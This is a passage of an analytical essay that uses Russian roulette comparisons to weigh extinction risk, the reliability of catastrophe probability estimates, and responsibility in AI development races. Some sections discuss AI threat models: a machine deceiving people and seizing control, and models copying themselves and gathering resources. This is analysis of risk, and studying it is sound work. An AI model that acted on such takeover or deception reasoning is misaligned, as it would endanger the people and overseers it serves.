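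The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known argument for this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so if a few people survived, nearly all of human history might still lie ahead.

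Counting deaths alone gives the opposite answer. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million. Parfit's ranking therefore depends on the value of the people who would have been born later and on whether the population recovers. If it stayed at 80 million forever, the smaller war would also prevent 99% of every later generation from being born, and the first difference would still be 99 times the second. If the population instead recovered after a thousand years and humanity went on to last a million, the second difference would be about a thousand times the first, even if almost no one lived during the thousand years before recovery.

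In *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Warren (2019) blames gut feelings for people's failure to think about the long term when they compare these disasters. That may explain the common answer, but it doesn't show the answer is wrong. Someone could think carefully about the next billion years and still believe that nobody is worse off for never being born.

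On the impersonal view, Parfit's argument makes the shared shot far worse than the separate ones. Suppose that 800 billion people would live after the present generation if humanity survived, with lives as good as those of people today. Together with the 8 billion people alive now, the shared shot puts 808 billion lives at risk, so a one-in-six chance of losing them is an expected loss of about 135 billion lives. The expected loss from the separate shots is 1.33 billion if the survivors rebuild. For the two gambles to be equally bad, the shared revolver would have to hold one bullet in about 600 chambers. It would need even more chambers if the future were longer or more populous.

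### People who would never exist

On the person-affecting view, this calculation should not count the 800 billion people who will exist only if humanity survives. Without them, the two gambles again have the same expected loss. Leaving them out also reverses the ranking of Parfit's two differences, making the first 99 times as large as the second.

A person-affecting view can still count what living people want for the future. A scientist may hope that others will finish her work, and a grandfather may care more about his family's future than about his own last years. If a person's life goes worse when her deepest hopes fail, even after her death, then a gamble with everyone's life puts the living at risk of a loss beyond their own deaths. The size of that loss depends on how much they care about what comes after them, and it is hard to see how it could approach the value Parfit placed on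 a billion years of human history.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause living people pain or death, and cause them various psychological traumas. As a contractualist, she asks what objections people could raise on their own behalf, and she concludes that only the last two reasons count. A person who never exists has no complaint about not having been born, and civilisation isn't a person who could complain about ending.

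Her account doesn't make the shared shot acceptable, since everyone alive can object to a one-in-six chance of being killed. But each person could make the same objection to a separate shot, so an *ex ante* contractualist would find the two gambles equally objectionable. Psychological trauma might make either gamble worse than the other. People who knew about the shared shot might despair that they could be the last generation, while the separate shots would traumatise billions of survivors whether or not anyone had warned them.

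Her account also implies that extinction would probably involve no wrong if everyone freely decided not to have children and the last people lived contentedly and died of old age, because there would be no victim. Many people will accept this, but others will think that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss even then, and that a theory which recognises only individual complaints must leave something out.

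In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue that contractualists need not reach Finneron-Burns's conclusion. They criticise her and Johann Frick for assuming that non-existence cannot harm people who might have existed, and that these people therefore have no claim to be brought into existence. They see nothing inherent in either philosopher's moral theory that rules out such a claim.

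If they are right, the shared shot threatens vastly more people with a loss they could object to. But if possible people have a claim to exist, a couple who decide against having a child would seem to owe a justification to every child they might have had. Almost all of these claims would also fail, because there are countless possible people and nobody could bring most of them into existence. A defender could say that the claims are weak and that parents' ordinary reasons easily outweigh them. But since contractualists don't add up small complaints, weak claims might not make extinction much worse than it already is for the people it kills.

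### Different guns

In an essay on climate change for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, questions the assumption in the analogies so far that everyone faces the same revolver. He imagines that someone seizes you while you are a guest and orders you to shoot yourself the next day. The gun has a great many chambers, and most hold bullets, some much more destructive than others. You must also draw a card that tells you where to aim. Some cards mean certain death. With others you would lose a leg or injure a little finger, and a few let you fire harmlessly out of the window.

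When you plead for mercy, your captors postpone the shot and give you rules to live by. If you follow them, they will take out some bullets, make others weaker and improve the deck. If you live as before, they will add bullets and replace the harmless cards with fatal ones. Some rules are just irritating, but others would change your whole way of life.

Kitcher wrote the essay after watching Democratic presidential candidates debate. He objected to one candidate's warning that people must act on the climate "before it is too late", because it suggested a choice between safety and doom. In Kitcher's version, people can always make the gamble better or worse, though they can't know the odds exactly and some danger will always remain.

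He then corrects his own story, which treats humanity as one player with one fate. Climate change gives people different guns and different decks. Some have mostly empty chambers and mild cards, and others have neither. The rules are also much harder for some people to follow than for others. He concludes that justice requires a fair division of the burdens, including redistribution, so that a few people don't hold almost unloaded guns while many others are doomed.

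His correction exposes a weakness in any single figure for the risk to humanity. Suppose four billion people each face a revolver with two bullets and the other four billion face no danger. The average risk is still one in six, and about 1.33 billion people will still die. But the people in danger can now object that others are safe, and this objection is stronger if the safe people loaded the guns or profited from them. If removing a bullet costs everyone the same, the safe half may refuse to pay, and some of the people in danger may be unable to afford it.

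Exposing everyone to the same risk would not remove every injustice either. Fleurbaey imagines a change in the climate that will either benefit the high latitudes and ruin the tropics or do the reverse. If nobody knows which will happen, each person's expected well-being might be the same as before. On a view that compares only people's expected well-being, the change would then be harmless, even though it is certain to leave the world more unequal and worse off overall. He thinks this is a serious fault in such views.

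Economists often treat society as one player. Martin Weitzman, who studied the economics of climate catastrophe, compared a society paying to reduce the risk of its destruction to a person paying to reduce the risk of her death. Rheinberger and Treich point out that several well-known models also use one representative person to stand for everyone. Such a model can show how much a society should spend on safety if its members agree and share the costs, but it can't show who should pay or whether the people in the most danger are treated fairly.

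Comparing humanity to a single player is more accurate for extinction, because no one would survive. Even then, people have different stakes. The woman with cancer in the surgery comparison would lose more from a delay than a healthy child would, and a technology's owners may expect most of its profits. Many disasters that could end in extinction would also affect people unequally at first. A nuclear war would kill people in the target cities first, and people on a remote island might die months later or not at all. For most catastrophic risks, people's chances of dying differ in the smaller disasters but are the same in the largest one.

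### Worse, equal or better

Bovens shows that the choice between the two gambles depends on which kind of difference a person wants to avoid. His square-root formula favoured the shared shot when he applied it to inequality between people. He also applies it to differences between possible outcomes, to represent a wish to avoid catastrophes. The separate shots leave five sixths of people alive whatever happens, so they now score 0.83. The shared shot could leave everyone alive or nobody, so it scores 0.69, which reverses the earlier scores. If someone applies the formula first between people and then between outcomes, both gambles score 0.69, and she has no reason to prefer either.

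He suggests that a policy maker may care more about avoiding a catastrophe when the worst result is death, and more about inequality when it is a ruinous medical bill, so he doesn't think either concern should always prevail. This favours the separate shots here, but only as a judgement about how much weight to give each concern.

The table compares the shared shot with eight billion separate ones, assuming equal guns and taking each concern alone.

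| What matters | The shared shot is |
|---|---|
| The total well-being of people alive now | equal |
| Each person's right not to be put at risk, or her prospects beforehand | equal |
| Equality between people afterwards | better |
| Sparing people bereavement | better |
| Avoiding the worst possible outcome | worse |
| The good lives that would come later | worse, probably by far |
| Preventing severe suffering above all | possibly better |

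The last row reflects the view, which Knutsson finds plausible, that preventing severe suffering matters much more than creating happiness. He doubts that positive well-being exists. If he is right, an empty future deprives nobody of anything good and contains none of the misery that a populated future might. Someone who believed this could think that the shared shot risks less harm than the separate ones, which would leave billions grieving and might be followed by much further suffering. This argument is close to Pettigrew's about a future of misery, but it doesn't depend on his assumptions about risk aversion.

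Knutsson uses this view to question some attempts to prevent extinction, not to defend gambling with people's lives. He thinks such attempts should generally not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. He also thinks that imposing a risk on someone is especially hard to justify when they haven't agreed to it and someone else stands to benefit. Every view in the table that favours the shared shot favours it over the near-certain killing of 1.33 billion people. Almost any gamble looks acceptable beside that, but the person holding the revolver also has the option of not firing.

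## Can the probability of a catastrophe be read like the odds of a revolver?

The one-in-six probability that a revolver will fire after a fair spin is a *chance*, a probability fixed by the set-up. When people put the risk of an existential catastrophe at one in six, their figure is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief, and isn't calculated from a known set-up. Two well-informed people can have very different credences.

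Everyone who understands the revolver should arrive at the same odds, one in six, and could check them by spinning the cylinder and firing at a wall a few thousand times. An estimate of the risk of catastrophe over the next century can't be checked this way, because the century happens only once. The contrast isn't absolute, though. Once the cylinder stops, the bullet is either under the hammer or somewhere else, so even "one in six" describes only what the players don't know.

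### How Ord arrived at one in six

Ord built his estimate from separate dangers. As Lofthouse reported, he gave AI that does not share human values a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, and engineered pandemics one in thirty. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists the other figures from his book: one in thirty for unforeseen man-made dangers, one in fifty for a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and permanent tyranny, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. If these dangers are independent, their combined probability is about 18%, close to his total, and AI accounts for more than half of it.

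In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained his AI figure as the product of two others. He thought there was a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. The 50% agreed with surveys of AI researchers and of the public. The 20% has less support, and Ord based it mainly on the fact that the people trying to make AI share human values find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He did not claim that AI would kill everyone, since a machine that had seized power might keep people alive for its own purposes. The largest part of his one in six is therefore a risk of losing control, which may or may not involve death, as the revolver analogy implies it would.

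Ord doesn't treat the figure as exact. He told 80,000 Hours that his estimate for AI is an average over a broad range, and that someone who put the risk at 2% would not be disagreeing with him by much. In his book, he warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls even that range surprisingly precise for such a subject. A threefold error in the AI estimate alone would change the comparison, since the total risk could be as low as 12%, slightly less than one bullet in eight chambers, or as high as 36%, more than two bullets in six.

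The probability also depends on how people respond to the danger. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* allows for future efforts to reduce the risks, and he compares humanity to a player who is heading for a game with two bullets but will probably remove one before firing. Events can change the probability too. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk of nuclear war had risen.

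A data scientist writing for ScienceAlert objected that estimates like Ord's are subjective because no observations confirm them. He still thought "one in six" worked well in public argument, since people might ignore one in 100 and panic at one in three. That would explain the figure's popularity without showing that it is accurate.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Some respondents were asked how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is close to the one-in-six odds of Russian roulette because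 some people gave much higher figures than the median. DailyAI reported that, depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad.

The question set no deadline and, like Ord's definition, covered more than extinction. People give very different answers to it. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that gave AI systems the original question word for word. Their 10% is hardly an independent estimate, because language models learn from what people have written, including articles about surveys like this one.

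Forecasters who try to persuade one another do not reach agreement either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a months-long tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the results in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, or about one bullet in 33 chambers. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, or about one bullet in 260 chambers.

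Whether experts or superforecasters give the higher probability can depend on the size of the disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters are evidently not complacent about AI in general, and they give low figures for extinction because they believe even a serious disaster would leave most people alive.

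The company leaders' figures that Stuart Russell uses in his accusation are harder to interpret. The 25% he attributed to Dario Amodei matches the top of a range Amodei gave on *The Logan Bartlett Show*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He was including misuse by people, organisations and states as well as faults in the AI itself, and such a catastrophe need not mean extinction. Elon Musk's 30% comes from TeamDay's summary of what Russell said Musk believed, so it is weak evidence of Musk's view and even weaker evidence of the actual odds.

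Expertise in AI may not help much with such questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Their answers may reflect their level of worry more than their knowledge.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and none of them works for extinction from AI.

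An insurer can work out a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but a forecaster estimating the risk of extinction from AI has no similar cases to use. People have compared it to the extinction of animal species and to the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither comparison helps predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The forecaster also lacks a theory like the one astronomers use to estimate the risk from large asteroids, which is based on how often small ones strike and how the frequency falls with size. No such theory exists for the future of a technology and the institutions that govern it. The forecaster therefore has to rely on her own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

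A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone's estimate of the risk of extinction is accurate. In one thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they predict. The first always reports it, but the second never goes below 1%, so she would report a one-in-a-million risk of extinction as one in 100, exaggerating it ten-thousandfold. Both would have excellent records, with almost the same scores, because their forecasts differ only on very unlikely events. Showing reliably which of them was better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

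They also doubt that policymakers know what to do with the numbers. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she considered herself an optimist about AI because she put the risk of catastrophe at only 15%, just below the one-in-six risk in a round of Russian roulette.

Their deeper objection is that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify the probability behind the restriction. They still favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, but they think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk.

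One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader also argued that if a good policy has to help when the risk is negligible, it should also have to help when the risk is high.

The roulette comparison suggests a similar reply. Suppose the housemate finds a revolver in a drawer and can't tell how many bullets it holds. With no reference class or theory, he could only guess at the odds. It would still be wrong for him to point it at the sleeping woman and pull the trigger, and absurd to argue that estimates of the danger were too unreliable to restrict his freedom. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the general point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. The shuttle broke apart, killing the crew. The engineers had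 no large trials to rely on either. People who have to choose, with doing nothing as just one of the options, have only rough and disputed probabilities to go on.

This reply works only if there is reason to think the object is a gun. Nobody can state the exact probability that a saucepan will explode, but the housemate can still reasonably pick one up. The 80,000 Hours interviewers told Ord that if ignorance alone were grounds for alarm, people would have to worry most about whatever they understood least. He agreed, and said he would be far less concerned about AI without the specific arguments that intelligence gave humans their power over other species and that a machine pursuing a goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the numbers does not refute those arguments, and a government could find them persuasive without being able to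 turn them into a percentage.

The two sides therefore disagree about who has to prove what. Häggström thinks developers should demonstrate that the risk is small before releasing a system. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who would restrict the developers. If AI is like the revolver in the drawer, Häggström is right, because the person who wants to fire should have to show that the gun is empty. If it is more like the saucepan, a ban would wrong people who had endangered nobody. The answer also depends partly on how severe the restriction is, since it takes less evidence to justify an inspection than a permanent prohibition.

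### The Trinity test

The odds of a catastrophe might seem easier to estimate in physics than in politics or technology. The Manhattan Project physicists in Baum's example worried about a specific reaction that could ignite the atmosphere. The heat of the Trinity test in July 1945 might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the reaction might spread if the fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it.

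Three of them, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, calculated that at any temperature the air would lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion, so the reaction would die out. In their report, as quoted by Häggström, they still wanted further work because of the complexity of the argument and "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The report is dated 1946, so the people who approved the test in 1945 cannot have read that sentence in its final form, but the experimental evidence was already lacking when they approved it.

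In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. By her account, he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. Later writers sometimes reported this limit as the calculated result. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said that ignition had been impossible, not just improbable.

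If Compton did set such a limit, it was not obviously strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. It is also hard to see how the calculation could have produced such a figure. Konopinski and his colleagues compared energy gained with energy lost. If they were right, the atmosphere could not burn, and the chance of ignition was zero. Three in a million makes sense only as a credence that they had made a mistake that hid a real danger.

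Häggström finds the same pattern in OpenAI's 2023 release of GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". GPT-4 didn't escape, just as the atmosphere didn't ignite, but in both cases the people in charge acted before they had finished checking the risks.

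### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this problem into a general argument about very small risks. Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability if the argument in the report is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is

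P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

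One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the error rate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that if every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted, and many flawed papers are never retracted. High stakes do not prevent such errors. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15 because, although they understood the underlying physics, they had left the contribution of one form of lithium out of their model. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

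Ord and colleagues' most detailed example is the particle accelerator. Some physicists had asked whether collisions in a new accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, could create a form of matter that would convert the earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the probability at less than two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. After the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety argument. They repaired it, and the corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

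When CERN built the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, critics worried about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive. They calculated that even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They thought nobody had grounds to be sure it was that low.

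The weak point in Ord and colleagues' reasoning is the probability of catastrophe if the safety report is wrong. They admit that nobody has much idea what value to use. A report's conclusion can be true even if its argument is bad, and most people who find an error in one will not suddenly expect the earth to vanish. But Ord and colleagues can reply that the report was supposed to be the reason for confidence, so if it fails, someone has to give another.

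Michelangelo Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not be dangerous. They argued that the black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would keep an electric charge, which would make the danger easier to rule out, and that if both claims were wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist. All three arguments had to fail for the collider to be dangerous. A single argument with a one-in-1,000 chance of error leaves a lot of room for doubt, but three independent ones leave far less.

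Critics may also worry that this reasoning forbids everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way a dropped pencil could end the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to. They accept that their own paper might be mistaken, but even if there were a 90% chance that it was, the one-in-a-billion risk in the example should still rise to about one in ten million.

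None of this is a reason to raise Ord's one in six. The correction matters for tiny probabilities because almost any mistake in estimating them would mean the real risk is larger. It hardly changes a moderate estimate, and it should lower an extremely high one. Hunt and Yampolskiy's claim that almost every chamber is loaded also depends on a chain of argument, and if that argument is flawed, fewer chambers are probably loaded than they think.

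### Pulling the trigger again

A player's total risk depends on whether he spins the cylinder again between shots. If he spins before every shot, his chance of being dead after *n* shots is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ. If he spins only before the first, each empty chamber raises the chance that the next shot fires, and the sixth is certain to fire if the first five did not.

| Shots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
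| Fresh spin each time | 17% | 31% | 42% | 52% | 60% | 67% |
| No new spin | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 100% |

The first row shows why Häggström objects to applying a limit such as Aaronson's 2% separately to each new AI model. He warns that after a few dozen releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the total risk passes 50% at the 35th release. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, developers would have to limit the risk from each one to about 1 in 1,700.

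Real releases may not be independent. Suppose the 2% is a credence that AI systems of a certain kind will turn on people as soon as anyone releases one. Then either the first release is fatal or none of them is, and the total risk of 35 releases is still 2%. This is like playing with a revolver that may not be loaded. Suppose the gun is equally likely to be empty or to hold three bullets, and the player spins the cylinder before each shot. The first shot has a 25% chance of killing him. If he survives four shots, the gun is probably empty, and the fifth has only about a 3% chance of killing him.

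Harmless releases are less reassuring because developers release a new model when it can do more than the last one, and a more capable model may be dangerous in a way that its predecessors were not. The risk per release could therefore rise over time, or it could fall as developers learn from earlier systems. Häggström's arithmetic is best taken as a warning against approving each release by itself, since the total risk lies somewhere between 2% and a much larger figure, and people who assess one release at a time will not notice where in that range it falls.

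It also matters whether a danger recurs. A 1% risk faced once is over when people survive it, but a 1% annual risk adds up to just over 50% after 69 years. Nuclear deterrence carries a recurring risk because the weapons remain ready each year. Ord's 10% estimate for AI is closer to a one-time risk. He describes a single transition in which humanity either keeps control of its future or loses it, so adding another 10% for the following century would be a mistake. If his total risk of one in six applied to every century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years, but he told 80,000 Hours that he thinks there is a decent chance people will begin to reduce the risk within the next hundred years.

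### Nobody observes a lost game

Häggström finished his paper just before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. No catastrophe followed, but this is only very weak evidence that the release was safe, because a release with a 2% risk of catastrophe would also have passed without one 98% of the time.

A long record is much better evidence. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers had together carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in 500 million. Ord infers that the natural risk is below about one in 2,000 per century. He points out that this reasoning doesn't apply to dangers that people have only recently created. He adds that even when people have long had the power to do something terrible and have rarely used it, the past is a poor guide if a hundred times as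 many people are about to gain that power.

Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% each year, the chance of getting through 80 years safely would be 45%. If it were 5%, the chance would be under 2%. Surviving this long is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but hardly any evidence against 1%. Someone who began by thinking that yearly risks of 1% and 0.1% were equally likely should still give the 1% figure a probability of about one in three.

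Those calculations treat survival as ordinary evidence, and some philosophers doubt that it is. A dead player can't report that the gun was loaded, and likewise no one could look back on a history in which humanity had died out. Tegmark and Bostrom found this gap in the Brookhaven argument. People on any planet that had merely been lucky would also see that their planet had survived, so the earth's survival may not show that the laws of nature are safe.

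In one thought experiment, 1,000 inhabited planets play four rounds of Russian roulette, spinning the cylinder afresh each time. Either every revolver has one bullet in its six chambers or every revolver is empty, and the survivors don't know which. About 482 planets would survive if the guns were loaded, and all 1,000 would if they were empty. One view is that survival is not evidence either way, because everyone who can ask the question has survived in both cases. The other view is that there would be about twice as many survivors if the guns were empty, so finding oneself among them favours empty guns by about two to one. An onlooker watching one planet chosen in advance would reach the same conclusion, which supports the second view because it seems odd for the onlooker and the player to draw different conclusions from the same four clicks.

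Ord gave another defense of his use of the record when 80,000 Hours pressed him on it. He said that if natural risks were high, few species would last 2,000 centuries, so nearly everyone who asked the question would be living early in their species' history. The interviewers objected that people might need most of that time to become clever enough to ask. Ord conceded that this raises unresolved complications, and that some theories of how to reason about one's own existence would create problems for parts of his book.

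Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the difficulty by using the time of Earth's formation as evidence instead of its survival. If disasters that destroy planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. But Earth formed late, when many similar planets were already old. They concluded from this that the risk from particle accelerators was below one in a trillion a year.

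For nuclear war, the dispute over whether survival is evidence of low risk matters less than it seems, because 80 years without one is too short to rule out a 1% yearly risk even if survival counts fully as evidence. Near misses are more useful because people survive them and can count them, whether the underlying risk is high or low. Hellman used them to argue that the danger was serious. They still don't give a probability like the revolver's, since someone has to judge how close each one came to war.

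## Who is responsible when no single person pulls the trigger?

In Russian roulette, one person loads the revolver, aims it and fires. With a nuclear arsenal, a warming climate or a new technology, different people take the steps that create the danger, and each can claim that someone else is responsible.

The British philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in "Five Types of Risky Situation", sorts risks by who decides to run them, who benefits and who may be harmed. One person can fill all three roles, as when an old hermit swims alone. When a mother has her child vaccinated, she decides, but the child gets both the protection and any side effects. A volunteer who runs into a burning house takes the risk for someone else's benefit. A factory owner who pollutes a river decides and benefits, while his neighbours may be harmed. If a judge lets a city build a dam that may flood a village, the judge decides,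 the city benefits and the villagers may be harmed.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) uses a model that Hansson developed with Hélène Hermansson. An analyst identifies the people at risk, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers, then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. Playing Russian roulette on a stranger is an obvious example, since the shooter decides and gets the thrill while the stranger faces the danger. Catastrophic risks have a similar pattern, but many more people fill each role.

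| | Who decides | Who benefits | Who faces the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette on a stranger | The shooter | The shooter | The stranger |
| A nuclear deterrent | A few leaders and officers, and voters indirectly | The state's citizens and allies, if it prevents a war | Those citizens, the enemy's citizens and neutral countries |
| Greenhouse emissions | Governments, companies and billions of consumers | Mostly people alive now, especially rich ones | Everyone, especially poor people and later generations |
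| A frontier AI company | Executives and investors, and governments that allow the work | Owners, staff and customers, and perhaps everyone | Everyone |

Presidents, motorists and AI executives may suffer from the disasters they risk, unlike a man who shoots at a stranger, but this does little to excuse them. They have a selfish reason to be careful, and they are not imposing a danger they would refuse to face themselves. A pilot who flies drunk risks his own life along with his passengers', and few people would think this makes him much less guilty.

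Sharing the danger protects other people only if the decision-maker has as much to lose as they do and no more to gain. Under the break-even formula, an executive who expects success to double the value of his life should accept a risk of up to 50%, while a customer who expects a 10% improvement in hers should accept no more than 9%. The danger may also come too late to restrain the person who creates it. An elderly minister who approves a coal plant will probably die before the worst of the warming it causes.

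### Dividing the blame

Spreading a catastrophic risk over many contributors doesn't make each share trivial. Suppose 10,000 engineers, managers and investors contribute equally to a project with a one-in-six chance of killing eight billion people. If they divide the expected deaths equally, each is responsible for about 133,000. Even if everyone on earth contributed equally to a danger of that size, each person's share would be a sixth of an expected death, the same as firing the revolver once at one stranger.

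People don't usually divide the blame for a joint act into shares. If two men plan a murder together, each is guilty of the whole murder, not half of it. The court in *Atencio* treated the surviving players similarly, because they had joined in the game. An AI company is also a joint enterprise, though a much looser one. A chief executive who knows the danger and could halt the work is far more responsible than a cleaner who knows nothing about it.

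This account is harder to apply to emissions, because most motorists share no plan and would prefer that everyone else drove less. Their strongest excuse is that their choices make almost no difference. An engineer at an AI company can offer a similar excuse, since the company would replace her within weeks if she resigned.

### The replacement defence

The engineer's excuse is weak if her replacement would do the same work. A hired killer can't excuse a murder by saying that his client would have hired someone else. The excuse is more persuasive if the replacement would be more dangerous. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more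 zealously.

Companies and states use this defence too. A coal exporter may say that its customers would otherwise buy dirtier coal, and a nuclear power may say that disarming would leave the world to a more aggressive rival. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of Anthropic, argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast would be reckless. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that companies will compete on safety.

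The defence is strongest when taking part lowers the total risk. Suppose the housemate learns that an intruder is about to fire a revolver loaded with three bullets at the sleeping woman. The intruder will leave only if the housemate first fires his own revolver, loaded with one bullet, at her. If he does, her chance of dying falls from one in two to one in six. If he has no other option, many people would think he may fire, and the woman might thank him afterwards.

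This conclusion depends on several conditions. The intruder must be almost certain to fire if the housemate doesn't, and the housemate's gun must hold fewer bullets than the intruder's. The housemate's shot must replace the intruder's, because if both men fire, her chance of dying rises to about 58%. The housemate must also have no safer way to protect her, such as waking her or calling the police. A company that uses this defence has to meet the same conditions. If it joins a race and its rivals carry on as before, it may only have added to the risk.

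Williams didn't think the lower risk settled what George should do. He objected to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best results, partly because it leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for his own actions. On this view, the zealous chemist would be responsible for the weapons he made, and George may refuse to make any. A utilitarian can reply that the people those weapons might kill care more about their own lives than about George's integrity.

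Even when the defence succeeds, it justifies the shot only given what someone else would do. The woman can accept that her housemate reduced the danger and still say that nobody should have fired at her. If the intruder uses the same excuse, that he came only because he thought the housemate was more dangerous, her complaint against both is much stronger.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, are equally likely to finish a powerful AI system first, and only the first launch matters. Each estimates that its own system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone and its rival's a 20% chance. Alpha calculates the risk as follows.

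| | Beta builds | Beta stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha builds | 15% | 10% |
| Alpha stays out | 20% | 0% |

If Beta is going to build anyway, Alpha can lower the risk from 20% to 15% by joining. Beta reasons the same way about Alpha, so both build and accept the 15% risk. If each had trusted the other to stay out, there would have been no risk.

Competition may also make both companies hurry. If haste adds three percentage points, the risk when both build is 18%, and joining still looks slightly better than letting the rival build alone. If haste adds more than five points, joining makes things worse even by the company's own figures.

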